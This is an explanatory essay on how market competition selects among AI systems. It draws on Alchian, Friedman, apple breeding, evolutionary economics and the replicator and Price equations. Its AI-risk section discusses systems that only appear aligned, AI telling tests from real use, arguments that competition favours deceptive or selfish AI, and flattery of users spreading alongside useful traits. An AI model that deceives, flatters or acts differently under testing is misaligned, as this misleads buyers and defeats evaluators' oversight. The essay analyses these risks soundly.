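# How Strongly Market Competition Selects Among AI Systems

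## What does it mean to say that a market selects among AI systems?

Market selection is the process by which competition changes the make-up of an industry. Firms and products that suit buyers grow and the others shrink, so the typical product on sale changes over time even if nobody redesigns anything. In the early 1950s, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used this idea to argue that competition could make firms behave as if they were maximizing profit. It is less clear how well the idea fits companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI), though they look like good candidates because there are few of them, they replace their products often, and many of their customers can change supplier.

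In ordinary speech, "selection" means choosing. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) gives the scientific sense, in which selection changes the composition of a population while its members keep the properties they had. Suppose half the bakeries in a town sell sourdough and the other half go bankrupt. The share selling sourdough rises from half to all, though no surviving bakery has changed. If every baker had instead learned to make sourdough, the share would have risen just as much without any selection. Selection usually involves choice, since customers decide where to buy their bread, but no customer decides what share of the town's bakeries will sell sourdough.

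### Three conditions, and an apple

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' success. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the conditions can apply to anything that varies and gets copied. In a market, they become variation (the products on offer differ), retention (a product keeps its traits from one sale to the next) and differential growth (some products' sales grow faster because of their traits).

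Apples meet all three. Quartz's *How the worst apple took over America* traces the Red Delicious to a chance seedling that an Iowa farmer cut down twice in the 1870s and then allowed to grow. More variation arose by accident. In 1923 a New Jersey grower noticed that one limb of a tree bore crimson apples while the fruit on the other limbs was still green. The nursery that owned the variety paid $6,000 for the limb, and growers began to look for similar mutations.

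Apple growers retain a variety by grafting. According to Scientific American's *We Are Living in a Golden Age of Apples*, apples do not breed true, because a seed from a Gala gets half its genes from whichever tree the bee visited before. Growers therefore attach a cutting from the tree they like to another tree's roots, so every tree of a variety is essentially a clone.

The next step was differential growth. *Meet the new apple boss* (Chokshi, 2018) reports that shoppers had started to take red as a sign of ripeness. Growers also liked red fruit, because apples that coloured before they ripened could go into storage early and their thicker skin hid bruises. By the 1980s the Red Delicious made up three quarters of the crop in Washington, the main apple-growing state. It had also developed traits that nobody had asked for, including a tough, bitter skin and mushy flesh.

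The reversal began in the 1990s, when the Gala and the Fuji entered American shops. The Honeycrisp, released in 1991, put taste and texture ahead of looks, according to the Minnesota Landscape Arboretum (2025), where breeders developed it. The trade association USApple (2026) expects the Gala to account for about 16% of American production, the Red Delicious 12% and the Honeycrisp 10%. Customers abroad help keep the Red Delicious in second place.

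In other markets too, selection does not imply improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that a population of firms would still undergo selection if a dictator closed the most efficient ones. Whether selection improves the population depends on the criterion for survival. A large market share also does not prove that buyers preferred the product. David Bedford, one of the Honeycrisp's breeders, told Scientific American that shoppers of the Red Delicious era "just didn't have any choice". Saying that a market selected for something is a claim about causes, which a list of survivors cannot establish alone.

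Much of the selection also happens before customers see the product. Bedford estimates that one seedling in 10,000 is good enough to release. According to the Minnesota Landscape Arboretum, each tree grows for five to ten years, and then a taster spends two or three minutes on it. A shopper at the grocery chain Giant then picks from a little over 20 varieties. The breeder selects far more severely than the shopper does, though the breeder is trying to guess what the shopper will like.

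Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat. If one divides faster, its share rises, though neither takes anything from the other. Similarly, a firm whose sales grow by 10% in a year when the market grows by 20% loses market share.

However, a market can run out of variants to select among. When selection only removes members, as bankruptcy does, each round leaves less variation for the next, and Hodgson and Knudsen show that the process must eventually stop unless something supplies new variants. Breeders and lucky mutations do this in the apple trade, and the companies that train the systems do it in AI.

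The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects exceptions that philosophers have found to Lewontin's conditions. Some populations meet all three conditions and still do not change, because they have settled into a stable mixture of types. Philosophers also object that the conditions don't specify what counts as the population, which matters more here. The population is easy enough to identify for apples but not for AI, and understanding why requires knowing what these companies make.

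### How companies make and sell an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number attached to it, called a weight. A large network has billions of weights, and they determine its behaviour, so copying the weights copies the network.

Training sets the weights by a method called gradient descent. The network produces an output, and a formula scores how far that output was from the desired one. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves every weight a small step the other way:

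new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. A single step achieves almost nothing, but the method works because a computer can adjust all the weights at once and repeat the step an enormous number of times.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound; with text, the usual task is to predict the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers turn it into one through post-training. People judge the network's answers, and further training makes the answers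 they prefer more likely. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, the check can replace the human judge. Post-training usually uses gradient descent too, now to increase reward. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and after release they often collect user feedback and train the model further.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason so few companies do it. A *vendor* is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them, such as Anthropic. A *model* is a named product line, such as Claude Sonnet. A *version* is one fixed set of weights, released on a given date and sold under its own name, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In everyday use, "model" can mean either a product line or a version, but the difference matters when asking what the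 market selects. Customers may not deal with a single version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several networks of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software.

It matters whether a market selects among versions, models or vendors, because they differ in how well they retain the traits customers chose. A version's weights are a file that a computer can copy perfectly, but versions do not last long. The next version of the same model has the same name and maker, but its weights may be entirely new, so whatever customers liked about the old one may not survive. Vendors last longer than versions or models, but they can change almost everything about themselves over that time.

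### Choosing among variants, or adjusting one

A product can get better through selection among many finished variants or through repeated adjustment of one. An apple breeder who wants crisper fruit cannot adjust an existing tree, so the breeder has to raise thousands of seedlings, taste their fruit and discard nearly all of them. The breeder learns only which seedlings did better. A cider maker has an easier job, because a sour batch can be sweetened with sugar and tasted again. One batch is enough, provided that the feedback shows which way to change it.

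Gradient descent works like the cider maker, but makes a separate correction to each of billions of parameters. Customers who switch vendors act more like the breeder. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, makes a similar distinction in biological terms. It compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism. It compares the decisions of developers, consumers and regulators about which systems to use, copy or ban to the evolutionary forces that determine whether an organism survives.

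The same survey also lists gradient descent as the most important selection pressure on today's systems. That is a looser use of the word than Hodgson and Knudsen would allow, because gradient descent changes a single network rather than a population. Although each step arguably "selects" one small change out of all the possible ones, nobody builds the rejected networks or offers them for sale. It is clearer to keep "selection" for changes in the make-up of a population, partly because we cannot compare the market with gradient descent if we define one as a case of the other.

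In practice, the two methods influence each other. The growers who looked for redder mutations were responding to what sold. An AI vendor can respond faster by looking at which answers its users prefer and adjusting the model's weights to produce more of them. Customers then change the product without any vendor gaining or losing a sale. Whether the market influences AI systems more in this way or through customers switching vendors is an important empirical question.

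### Why it matters for AI risk

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues what the people it serves want. Buyers cannot check this directly, because they cannot read a system's aims from its weights, and even the people who trained it cannot do so reliably. Buyers can see the system's behaviour, such as its answers, finished tasks and tone. *Apparent alignment* is behaviour that looks to buyers as if the AI pursues what they want, whether or not it does.

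An aligned system will normally look aligned, so a market that rewards the appearance of alignment doesn't in itself select against alignment. But it rewards systems that only look aligned just as much. This becomes a problem when those systems cost less to produce than aligned ones, or are more pleasant to deal with. Similarly, redness was a reasonable sign of a ripe apple until growers propagated the trees whose fruit turned red first.

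Economists know this problem from the market for used cars, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses as an illustration. The seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not, so the buyer discounts the seller's assurances and a good car may go unsold. The problem could be worse with AI, because someone who follows subtly slanted advice or installs software with a well-hidden flaw may never discover it, while the apple buyer discovers the truth at the first bite. Even with apples, the correction took decades. Testing before purchase helps, but less than one would hope, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for AI systems to distinguish tests from real use.

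Even a buyer with perfect information might favor a harmful AI system, because the harm can fall on somebody else. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on whether training for market success can make language models misaligned, gives the example of a company that uses AI to write sales pitches. The company keeps the extra profit from a more persuasive pitch, but if the pitch is deceptive, most of the harm falls on the public.

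Strong market selection could therefore favour AI that only appears aligned, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will favour selfish and deceptive systems. Under weak selection, the result would depend on training and the vendors' intentions. This is good if vendors are careful and their methods work, but customers will not stop vendors who are careless.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes a case in which competition helps the user. A doctor consults AI systems built by rival drug companies, each biased towards its maker's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel out, and the doctor can do as well as with a single aligned system by playing the systems off against one another. This is competition without selection, because it works even if no company gains or loses market share. But the systems must have different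 faults, since a fault they all shared, such as a habit of flattering the user, would not cancel out.

Economic research on how markets select among AI systems is still new. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), how competition shapes which AI agents companies train and deploy is an important open question that economists have the tools to answer. Much of the answer depends on how strong the selection is and whether it acts on vendors, models or versions. We can measure the strength in bits, where each bit is one halving of the field of candidates.

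## Does competition make firms act as if they were optimizing?

Economists usually predict what a firm will do by assuming that it maximizes profit. In 1939, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, describes the long dispute that followed over how managers think. Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), answered that managers' reasoning matters less than either side supposed, because competition determines which managers stay in business. If competition is strong enough, an economist who knows what is profitable can predict what an industry will look like. With competition that strong, we could also predict what sort of AI will be sold from what buyers reward, whatever the vendors intend.

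### Surviving without foresight

Alchian starts from a problem that the economist Gerhard Tintner had raised. When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible profits. Suppose one plan will earn between $1 million and $2 million, and another will bring anything from a $2 million loss to a $6 million profit. The second has the higher average but could easily turn out worse. A manager can choose between them based on how much risk the firm can stand, but can't simply choose the plan that makes the most profit, because nobody knows which plan that is until afterwards.

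Alchian argued that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. Any positive profit is enough, even if it isn't the largest possible. To make one, a firm needs to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

Armen Alchian used an example to show how little foresight firms need to act as if they were optimizing. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago and pick their roads at random, but only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with good planning. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the travellers. If the petrol moved to another road, the traffic would move too, even though no traveller had changed route,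 because the people stranded on that road could start again and the others would run out.

The same reasoning applies to an industry. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. The firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive. Selection in the strict sense, in which no firm changes, therefore reduces the average firm's use of labour, as the textbook predicts.

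Luck can also produce survivors that look skilful. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen, because the number falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time. A company that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by chance. We cannot tell without knowing how many companies started out and how large their gambles were.

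Real managers have aims, so Alchian then added two ways firms adapt, one of which is imitation. Managers who cannot calculate the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional mark-up. They often copy badly, but sometimes a mistake is an improvement, and others copy it. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

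Alchian had much less faith in the other way, trial and error. A firm can improve step by step only if it can tell whether each step succeeded, and only if no step toward the best policy makes results worse. If a step does make results worse, the firm can get stuck, like a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks that climbs to the top of one rock but may have to come down again to reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, the firm cannot compare this year's policy with last year's. Alchian thought the evidence was strongly against these conditions holding in business.

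Levallois finds that the argument in Alchian's paper is chiefly statistical, although the paper is famous for its biology. Alchian had trained as a statistician, and at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, he found that the usual formula for predicting how much labour an aircraft would need was wrong by 25% on average. He came to treat firms rather like the molecules of a gas, whose overall pressure is quite predictable even though nobody can say where any one molecule will go next. Alchian said in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology, which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help.

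This statistical argument depends on large numbers, though. If thousands of travellers choose at random among ten roads, someone will almost certainly take the right one. If only four travellers choose, the chance that nobody takes it is 0.9⁴, or about two in three. The argument is therefore weaker when applied to a handful of AI vendors.

### Friedman's stronger claim

In 1953, Friedman defended the assumption of profit maximization against critics who called it unrealistic. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are true. One of his examples was the theory that leaves on a tree are positioned as if each had worked out how to get the most sunlight, given the position of its neighbours. Leaves cannot work anything out, but the theory correctly predicts that they will generally be denser on the south side. Similarly, we can predict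 an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he quickly calculates the angles. If we ask the player how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out, and a businessman may say that he prices at average cost. Friedman thought neither man's answer tested the theory that predicts his behaviour.

The predictions come out right for the billiard player because he would not otherwise be an expert. For firms, Friedman's explanation was natural selection. A firm may decide by habit or even by chance, but if its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximizer, it prospers and can expand. Otherwise, it loses resources and needs outside money to keep going. The *as-if argument* is that economists can model firms as maximizing profit because competition removes those that do not come close.

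Alchian argued only that the market selects from actions that firms have really tried, "not from some set of perfect actions". Suppose the cheapest possible way of delivering a parcel costs $5, but the firms in a city use methods that cost $8 and $10. Competition may close the $10 firms and push the price down towards $8, but no lower. An economist who assumed perfect maximization would predict $5. Alchian thought an economist who expected firms to converge on the optimum might be "pushing his luck too far". Levallois reads him as trusting that industries would fill up with maximizing firms, which is hard to reconcile with this passage.

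Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke tried to close the gap in 1951. He argued that where firms compete hard, only those close to the optimum will earn enough to survive in the long run, so an economist can predict as if every firm knew how to maximize. But hard competition among the parcel firms does not create the $5 method. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the later theory, makes the general point that selection works only on behaviour that is already present.

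### Purpose, pressure and persistence

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 to biological analogies for firms, because firms act on purpose. She argued that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, whereas it makes sense as someone's attempt to achieve something. A 2017 Liberty Fund essay develops her objection by arguing that an entrepreneur has to discover a profitable strategy before the market can select it. Penrose also objected on political grounds. As Levallois points out in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she feared that the analogy made the growth of large firms look natural and even inevitable, and so drew attention away from ethics and public policy.

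Alchian could accept most of this, since his random travellers were only a device and he had never denied that managers have purposes. Penrose also objected that an economist who could tell which firms would survive would in effect know how to make a profit. Alchian replied that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case (Gojon 2023). This seems right, since most people know that a restaurant needs good food and a low rent, but few of them could run one.

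Penrose's 1953 rejoinder made a stronger objection. According to Gojon, she objected that Alchian had simply assumed that competition was intense. Survival gives the same results as profit maximization only if it is, because firms that don't maximize profits can survive when competition is weak. The theory cannot establish how intense competition is, so that requires evidence about each industry.

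The argument also had no equivalent of genes. Levallois notes that Alchian never made clear what keeps a firm's behaviour the same over time, which Penrose and later Sidney Winter, in 1964, considered a serious weakness. The problem is worse for Friedman, who allowed firms to decide by chance. A shop that set its prices every week by rolling dice might make a good profit in a lucky week and open a second branch, but the second branch would roll dice too, so good prices would be no more common than before. Growth spreads a behaviour only if firms keep that behaviour after they grow. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a theory in which selection acts on firms' lasting habits.

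### Patience and prices

Selection also requires profit to turn into growth. Winter assumed that firms expand by reinvesting what they earn, so the most profitable grow fastest. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) modeled an economy where firms' only source of money is their own earnings. Each owner decides every year how much of the firm's revenue to spend and how much to reinvest.

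In this model, a firm's survival depends on the return on an extra dollar invested in it, multiplied by its owner's discount factor. The discount factor measures patience. An owner with a factor of 0.95 values enjoyment next year at 95% of the same enjoyment now. If the result of this multiplication stays sufficiently far higher for one firm than for another, the second firm's share of the capital shrinks towards zero. Suppose an efficient firm turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner's discount factor is 0.95, while a less efficient firm turns each dollar into $1.08 and its owner's factor is 0.97. The results are 1.045 and about 1.048, so the less efficient firm has the higher one.

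efficient firm: 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

less efficient firm: 1.08 × 0.97 ≈ 1.048

If these figures persisted, the less efficient firm would take over because its owner reinvests more. When owners are equally patient, a profit maximizer drives out a rival with consistently lower returns, as Friedman predicted, provided that the rival's returns do not improve as it invests more.

Even if every surviving firm maximizes profit, the economy may be inefficient. Tjalling Koopmans warned in 1957 that if selection is our reason for believing in profit maximization, we should put selection itself into the theory and see what it implies. Blume and Easley did this and found that his concern was justified, because firms change prices as they grow, and prices change which firms are profitable. Suppose some power stations burn coal and others gas. If coal is cheap, the coal stations earn more and expand, but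 their expansion raises the price of coal and gives gas the advantage. The industry may settle into a stable mixture, as textbook theory predicts. But if prices respond strongly enough to output, it can swing back and forth forever, with too much capital in one kind of firm or the other.

The instability Blume and Easley describe comes from the firms themselves, but outside changes can have a similar effect. If market conditions change too often, no strategy succeeds for long, just as no driver leaving Chicago would get far if the petrol stations moved every hour.

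### When investors decide who grows

Firms can also grow with outside funding. Friedman treated this as an exception that might keep a bad firm going, while others hoped that investors would strengthen selection by refusing to fund such firms. Blume and Easley show that if all investors judge firms correctly, bad firms never open, so the market has none to remove. If investors disagree, a badly run firm can last as long as the investors who believe in it have money. Selection among firms then depends largely on whether markets take money away from investors with false beliefs.

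A betting game shows why they might. Ann and Bob have $100 each and bet on a fair coin. Ann correctly thinks heads has a 50% chance, and Bob thinks 60%. Each divides the stake according to those beliefs, so Ann puts $50 on heads and $50 on tails, while Bob puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. The winning bets share the whole pot in proportion to their size. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets 50/110 of the $200, or about $91; if tails, 50/90 of it, or about $111. They then bet everything again in the same proportions. Each head multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 50/60, and each tail multiplies it by 50/40, so one of each gives:

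(50/60) × (50/40) = 25/24

That is a gain of about 4% for every two tosses. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, Ann has almost eight times as much as Bob, and in the long run she has nearly everything.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a much more general version. Its main condition is that markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible event. All else equal, such markets favour people who update their beliefs correctly on the evidence, as long as they gave the truth some chance to begin with. Patience also affects who survives in these economies, but attitudes to risk do not. If Ann spent 3% of her money between tosses and Bob spent nothing, Bob would win in the end.

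The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe investors who are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. A better-informed investor may sensibly respond by saving less, and so gradually drop out of the market while the optimists remain. No real market is complete, since nobody can buy insurance against every way an AI vendor might disappoint. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that markets eliminate poor forecasters when there is an upper limit on people's endowments, or on their reluctance to gamble a given fraction of their wealth, but that the result does not extend much further.

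### Why a profit maximizer goes bankrupt

The most surprising result is that maximizing profit can itself be fatal. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random around a positive average. Its capital at any time is what it started with, plus everything it has earned, minus everything it has paid out:

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

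The firm fails if Y ever reaches zero. Profit here means the expected total of all future payouts, discounted at the interest rate.

An owner who maximizes this total has to decide when to take money out. When the firm is close to bankruptcy, an extra dollar kept in it is worth more to the owner than a dollar paid out, because it reduces the risk of losing the business. This advantage shrinks as the reserve grows and disappears at some level. The best policy is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches that level, and then to pay out any excess. But if the reserve never grows past a fixed level, a long enough run of losses will eventually wipe it out. Dutta and Radner prove that a firm following this policy fails with certainty and has a finite expected life.

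A more cautious owner can do better at surviving. If the firm earns m a year on average, with variance s, and pays out a steady amount w that is less than m, then:

chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

Suppose a firm earns an average of $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $10 million, so that s is 100, and the owner takes out $5 million a year. The firm has an 86% chance of surviving forever if it starts with $20 million, and a 98% chance if it starts with $40 million.

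Investors do not prevent this, because they demand only the going rate of return and will fund owners who don't maximize. If some firms are more productive than others, their owners can pay that rate and use the surplus to build up reserves. As new firms keep entering, the cautious survivors accumulate while the maximizers fail, and the maximizers' share of the population tends to zero. Dutta and Radner identify one case in which the as-if argument still works. If others could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would never fund a less productive one. Rivals cannot copy an AI system in this way unless they obtain its weights.

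Defenders of the as-if argument have some good replies. The theorem concerns which firms remain after an unlimited time, and a firm that eventually fails can still last very long. Takeovers might remove managers who hoard cash, though Dutta and Radner think the cost of a takeover would leave some slack. And in one of their examples, the surviving firm's owner takes no pay but otherwise runs the business exactly as the maximizer does until the day the maximizer would have failed, so customers would not notice any difference. The result therefore casts more doubt on predictions of how much cash firms keep than on predictions of what they sell.

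Friedman would probably reply that the assumption that firms optimize keeps giving correct predictions. He thought that economists' long experience of using it without contradiction was better evidence for it than natural selection, though he admitted that this evidence was extremely hard to document. Such evidence doesn't help much with a new industry such as AI, where economists have little experience.

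### What the as-if argument requires

A market that does not meet some of the following conditions can still select in Alchian's sense, by favouring the better firms among those that exist. But we cannot then infer that the survivors are close to the best possible.

1. **Variety.** Some firm must already be doing something close to optimal. This is more likely with many different firms than with a few similar ones.
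2. **Persistence.** A firm's behaviour must last long enough for growth to spread it, or others must copy it accurately.
3. **Pressure.** Competition must be intense enough that firms well short of the optimum lose money.
4. **Growth that follows profit.** Successful owners must reinvest, and investors must not keep unsuccessful firms going.
5. **Stability.** What pays must stay much the same for as long as selection takes, even as the growth of the winners changes prices.
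6. **Limited luck.** Differences between firms must matter more than chance, and good firms must have enough in reserve to get through a run of losses.

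## How do differences in growth change what a market sells?

Competition can change an industry even when it falls well short of making firms behave optimally. If the better firms grow faster than the rest, they make a growing share of what customers buy. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson, 1982) models this process. Each firm in the model has *routines*, habitual ways of doing things that carry over from year to year. These supply the persistence that Winter had found missing from the as-if argument. A bakery's recipe is a routine, and so is its habit of charging twice the cost of the ingredients.

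### One year at a time

*Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) describes three kinds of routines that firms have in evolutionary models. Production routines include the firm's technology. Investment routines determine how much the firm grows or shrinks given its profits. Search routines govern how the firm tries to find something better. In principle a firm could search for a better investment rule, or even a better way of searching, but in the published models it looks only for better production techniques.

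Suppose an industry consists of two mills, each able to make 1,000 bolts of cloth a year. Mill A's methods cost $8 a bolt and mill B's cost $9.50. A year in the model goes like this:

1. Both mills produce what their looms allow, using their usual methods.
2. The amount on sale determines the price. With 2,000 bolts, it is $10.
3. Mill A makes a profit of $2 a bolt, or $2,000 in all. Mill B makes 50 cents a bolt, or $500.
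4. Each mill invests its profit. If $20 buys the machinery for one more bolt a year, mill A expands by 100 bolts and mill B by 25.
5. A mill that is dissatisfied with its profit searches for a better technique, and adopts what it finds if that would pay.

The next year 2,125 bolts come to market. If buyers spend the same total on cloth as before, the price falls to about $9.41, and mill B loses 9 cents on every bolt even though it is no worse at making cloth than it was. It now has a good reason to search for a better method, either by trying to invent one, which may fail, or by imitating mill A. If it imitates perfectly, the two mills have the same costs and mill A stops gaining market share.

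Nelson and Winter's simulations had more firms and left much to chance. In one version, a firm whose return on capital reached 16% did not search for better techniques. The other firms did search, but might not find one. The more of the industry's output a technique accounted for, the more likely a firm was to find it by looking at its rivals.

These models can reproduce the broad history of rich economies, in which wages, output per worker and machinery per worker all rise while the return on capital stays roughly level. As Nelson explains, an innovator makes profits and expands, which increases the demand for labour and raises wages. Higher wages make labour-saving techniques more profitable, so firms that happen to find one adopt it. If profits are unusually high, firms invest more, which pushes wages up and profits back down.

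Standard growth theory, in which the economy is always in equilibrium, explains the same trends. But it does not easily explain why firms in the same industry differ so much in productivity, and for so long. Such differences are expected in Nelson and Winter's model, because firms are always discovering techniques that their rivals have not yet copied.

### Large firms, innovators and imitators

One explanation for why a few firms dominate an industry is that luck accumulates. If a thousand identical firms each toss a coin every year and double in size on heads, then after ten years about one of them will have doubled every time and be 1,024 times its original size. Nelson and Winter (1978), in *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition*, attributed the luck to uncertainty about whether research will succeed. Their simulated industries became more concentrated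 when technology advanced quickly and firms found it hard to imitate each other. Concentration also depended on whether large firms kept expanding or held back to avoid driving down the price.

An early lead tends to grow because a technique that saves $1 a unit is worth more to a firm that makes more units. The larger firm can also afford more research. Economists had long asked whether society must accept concentrated industries to get innovation. In these simulations, rapid innovation also makes an industry more concentrated.

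Some of the simulated firms paid for original research, while others only copied. The copiers could do as well as the innovators or better because they avoided the cost of research. If they also expanded aggressively, they could take market share from the firms whose discoveries they were using. Selection then leaves fewer firms doing the research that the whole industry relies on.

Gerald Silverberg, Giovanni Dosi and Luigi Orsenigo explored this problem in a 1988 model that Nelson summarizes. One of two technologies starts out worse but has more potential, which firms can realize only by learning from using it. A firm that switches early wins if it learns quickly and can keep the lessons to itself. If its rivals can learn those lessons too, they can wait and adopt the technology later without making the same mistakes. If every firm waits, none of them learns how good the technology could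 become.

### The speed of selection

If we leave out search and imitation, we can describe the rest of the process with a single equation. Let s_i be the market share of firm i and f_i its fitness, measured here by the growth rate of its sales. The *replicator equation* gives the rate at which its share changes:

ds_i/dt = s_i(f_i − average f)

The average growth rate of firms, weighted by their market shares, equals the growth rate of the whole market. Suppose a firm has 10% of the market and its sales grow at 30% a year while the market grows at 20%. Its share rises at a rate of 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01, or one percentage point a year.

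A firm that starts small takes a long time to change what the market sells, even if it is much fitter than its competitors. Suppose a new vendor has 1% of the market, and its growth rate stays 50 percentage points a year above everyone else's. At first it gains half a point of market share a year, and it needs about nine years to reach half the market. By then it is gaining 12.5 points a year. After that its gains shrink because fewer customers are left to win.

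The biologist Ronald Fisher worked out in 1930 what determines the speed of selection. If each member's fitness stays the same, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness:

d(average f)/dt = variance of f

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It appears here because a firm further above average gains share faster, and each point of share it gains raises the average more. Doubling the differences between firms therefore makes selection four times as fast. If there are no differences, there is no selection, even if customers change supplier every week.

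In the example of the new vendor, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, when the vendor has 1% of the market, and 0.0625 when it has half. Selection is therefore about 25 times faster at the midpoint than at the beginning, although the vendor has not improved.

*Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) applies this reasoning to competing firms. If firms with lower costs grow proportionately faster, the industry's average cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance in costs. Nelson similarly argues that the spread of better techniques raises productivity more when firms differ widely than when most already use the best one.

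Metcalfe also considered increasing returns, where a firm becomes more efficient as it grows. Fitness then changes with size, so the firm with the best method may not win. A rival with a slightly worse method but a head start may have lower costs because it is bigger.

The replicator equation is true by arithmetic if fitness just means measured growth. It becomes a theory, and so could be wrong, only once we specify what fitness depends on. In Nelson and Winter's model, fitness depends on profit, which is reasonable but not always right. The managers of a profitable firm may not want to expand, and a mediocre supplier can grow quickly because its main customer is growing.

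### Traits that come along with the winners

Selection changes more than the trait that customers care about. If firms keep their traits as they grow, the average of any trait z changes at a rate equal to its covariance with fitness:

d(average z)/dt = covariance of f and z

The covariance is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster, whether or not the trait causes the growth. Suppose customers choose couriers only for punctuality, and the punctual couriers happen to have noisy vans. As those couriers grow, the streets get noisier, though no customer wanted noise. The thick skin of Red Delicious apples spread partly in this way, along with the colour that shoppers wanted.

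This also makes it hard to tell what the market is selecting for. Someone who noticed that noisy couriers were growing might conclude that customers like noise. If punctual couriers charge more, they may grow no faster than average, and the same observer might conclude that customers don't value punctuality. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) develops tools for measuring selection that is confounded, meaning mixed up with other influences. The basic method is to compare firms that are alike in other respects, such as two equally punctual couriers, one with noisy vans and one with quiet ones. There are only a handful of AI vendors, so there may be no two similar enough to compare in this way.

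Competition among AI systems is particularly likely to spread traits that buyers did not choose, because a customer who uses a version gets all of its traits at once. If the versions that are best at programming also tend to flatter their users, buyers who care only about programming will make flattery more common.

Differences in growth have a lasting effect on what a market sells only if the traits that caused them carry over to later versions of the product. A vendor may gain customers because its rival's service broke down for a week, but this doesn't make its next version any better. Biologists say that selection works on heritable differences, which parents pass on to their offspring. The equivalent in a market is the part of a product's advantage that its successor keeps. For AI, this depends on how the vendor builds the next version.

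### Separating selection from improvement

Real firms change while they are growing and shrinking, so the average product can improve for two reasons. Customers may move to the better firms, or the firms may get better. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + average of (w × Δz) / average w

Here w is a firm's growth factor (this year's sales divided by last year's), and Δz is the change in the firm's own trait. The averages and the covariance weight each firm by its original share. The first term of the *Price equation* measures selection between firms, and the second measures change within them.

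Suppose three vendors make up the whole market, and we score each one's product on some trait, such as how well it writes software.

| Vendor | Share before | Trait score | Growth factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4587 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.3028 |
| C | 0.20 | 6 | 1.3 | 0.2385 |

Before growth, the average score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.40. The market grows by a factor of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.09. Vendor C's share becomes 0.2 × 1.3 / 1.09, or about 0.24, and the other shares are calculated the same way. The new shares raise the average score to about 3.56.

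The first term of the Price equation gives the same answer. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 3.88 − (1.09 × 3.40) = 0.174. Dividing this by 1.09, the average of w, gives 0.16. The second term is zero because no vendor has changed.

Now suppose that every vendor also raises its own score by 0.5. The second term becomes 0.5, and the average rises by 0.66 to about 4.06. Selection accounts for 0.16 of that, or about a quarter. Vendor C's sales grew by 30% while vendor A's did not grow at all, which is a large difference for one period, but the modest improvement by every vendor still raised the average about three times as much as selection did.

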